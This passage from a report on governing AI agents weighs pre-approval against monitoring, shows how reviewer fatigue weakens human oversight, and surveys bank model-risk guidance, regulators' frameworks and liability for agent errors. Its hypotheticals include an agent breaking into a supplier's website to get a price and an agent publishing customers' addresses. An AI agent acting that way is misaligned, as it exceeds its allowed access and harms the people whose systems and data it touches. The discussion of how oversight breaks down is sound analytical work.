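The case for requiring approval before an action is strongest when the damage can't be repaired. Monitoring and auditing come too late for a signed contract or a payment to a fraudster. A manager may also know things that aren't in any agent's files, such as that a customer is about to cancel. Approval can be worthwhile even when it is imperfect. In the experiment on overreach, people stopped 60% of the actions that should not have gone ahead.

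*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues the opposite for software. Agents produce more code than people can read, so if a company keeps human review, the review queue limits everything else, and hurried reviewers no longer provide a real check. The paper lists the purposes of code review as finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping the team informed, and concludes that agents can serve all of them at lower cost. The argument about the queue is sound, but the best reviewing agent in the benchmark above still missed a fifth of the bugs people had found. The list also omits having someone with authority accept the risk, which matters to a company's customers.

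The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because people review less carefully when they have to approve more often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve". The paper shows that safety can therefore start to fall well before every action goes to a person.

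Suppose a fleet of agents takes 500 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and a program sends the actions that look riskiest to a manager first. The catch rates in this example are invented.

| Actions sent to the manager | Dangerous ones among them | Share of these the manager catches | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 2.9 |
| 50 | 8 | 90% | 7.2 |
| 500 | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |

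Sending the manager every action stops fewer dangerous ones than sending a tenth. Sending only five stops the fewest, so the manager's fatigue doesn't justify cutting approvals to almost none. A company can find its best number by planting known errors among the requests and recording how many the manager catches at different volumes. In the middle row, the program never sends two of the dangerous actions, so the company has to stop or limit them through permissions, spending limits or an audit that finds them in time.

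### What banks must check

In 2011, long before AI agents existed, the US Federal Reserve issued guidance to banks on checking financial models. The guidance, SR 11-7, became the standard text on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. It called for validation by people who had not developed the model.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which a model is critically examined by people with the expertise to judge it, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The managing agent in Anthropic's shop had the standing, but it had little independence because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper.

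Under the guidance, reviewers validate a model by examining its design and assumptions, comparing its output with what happened, and monitoring it as conditions change. They normally validate a model before its first use. If a bank can't wait, it should tell users about the model's limits and consider restricting its use. The guidance also recommends looking at models together, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions. That recommendation would cover a wrong electricity price that an entire fleet reads from one file.

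The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving", but under the same footnote a bank's general risk management should determine suitable controls. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that banks therefore still need controls on these tools. The guidance also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

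The exclusion applies to the agent but does not clearly apply to what the agent builds. Suppose an agent at a large bank writes a workbook that values companies from their future cash flows. The agent falls outside the guidance because it is a generative system. But the workbook applies financial theory to produce an estimate, so if it is complex enough, it appears to meet the definition of a model even though an agent wrote it. The guidance doesn't address this case explicitly. If such workbooks do count as models, 40 agents that each build one a day would give the bank 40 models to validate daily. That would take 14 reviewers if each validated three a day. A workbook that only multiplies electricity use by price would not need validation.

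The guidance is also not strictly binding. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of the law, or against unsafe practices that result from managing model risk badly.

### A separate framework for agents in banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners named after the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC says it applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. It suggests stricter controls where a failure could have more serious consequences, however simple or advanced the technology. A basic program that can move money may need more oversight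 than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC's framework distinguishes approval before an action from monitoring by someone who can intervene. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may choose between them based on how autonomous the system is, how many actions it takes, what their consequences are and whether they can be reversed. This is similar to the sorting described above. But the framework sets no enforceable requirements, and much of it describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

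Supervisors had been asking about AI before then. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve raise it in every routine examination, mostly to gather facts. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own list of questions and risk levels in September. That month, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies' exclusion of agents, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

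### Other rules and what they leave out

Outside bank supervision, most rules cover particular uses of agents rather than agents in general. US law requires managers of listed companies to assess the company's controls over financial reporting. Companies usually have one person prepare a figure and another approve it. If one agent does both, or if two agents share a model and a login, the approval is not an independent check.

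The four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum published a joint paper on agents in 2026. *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports their view that existing law covers agents and that the organisation using an agent remains responsible for complying with the law. The regulators suggest keeping traceable logs and requiring human approval at certain points, but their paper does not set policy.

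| Rules | What they ask for | Ordinary work they leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | Validation of complex models | The agents themselves, simple spreadsheets, most software |
| OCC framework | Questions for examiners about banks' use of agents | Work at companies that the OCC doesn't supervise |
| US financial-reporting controls | Reliable published accounts | Forecasts and code that don't affect the accounts |
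| UK regulators' joint paper | Compliance with existing law | No general duty to have a person read forecasts or code |
| FINRA, which oversees US brokers | Supervision of a broker's business, whatever the technology | Work at companies that aren't brokers |
| EU AI Act | Effective human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness | Most business forecasting, pricing and programming |

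None of these rules would require anyone at the warehouse company to read the forecast or the pricing tool before it goes live.

### Who answers for the error

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected the idea that a company can blame an AI agent for harm the agent causes. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, which Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC*, Ferguson compared agents to tools. He said that if a person tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He also said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had done what it was told.

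Brinsa notes that no statute, rule or court decision supports these remarks, and that Ferguson has not always favoured holding AI companies liable. In 2024, Ferguson opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a provider is responsible only if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. Five days after the Reuters event, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

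Refusing to blame the agent leaves open which people or companies are responsible. Brinsa distinguishes the developer, who decides how the system behaves and whether it asks for confirmation, from the company that gives it access and the user who makes the request. Suppose the warehouse company's coding agent publishes customers' addresses. The agent's developer may have let it publish without confirmation, the company may have given it the whole customer database, and an employee may only have asked for a list of delivery areas. A court could find the developer and the company at fault but not the employee.

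Customers will normally seek compensation from the company they dealt with. Deloitte, for instance, repaid part of its fee even though a chatbot had produced the errors. A company can try to recover its loss from the AI vendor if their contract allows it. Insurance may not cover the loss. An opinion piece in American Banker cites a report that standard policies leave significant gaps in coverage for generative AI.

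Criminal law fits agents less well. The main US hacking statute applies to a person who intentionally enters a computer without permission. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents. If a company's research agent broke into a supplier's website to find an electricity price, a prosecutor might struggle to show that anyone at the company had intended the break-in.

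The outcome of most of these disputes will depend on records. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs that show who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits were in force. In the developer survey, only 41 of 203 respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Without such a log, the warehouse company could not show whether the outdated electricity price came from its own instructions, the agent's choice of page or a supplier's incorrect tariff.
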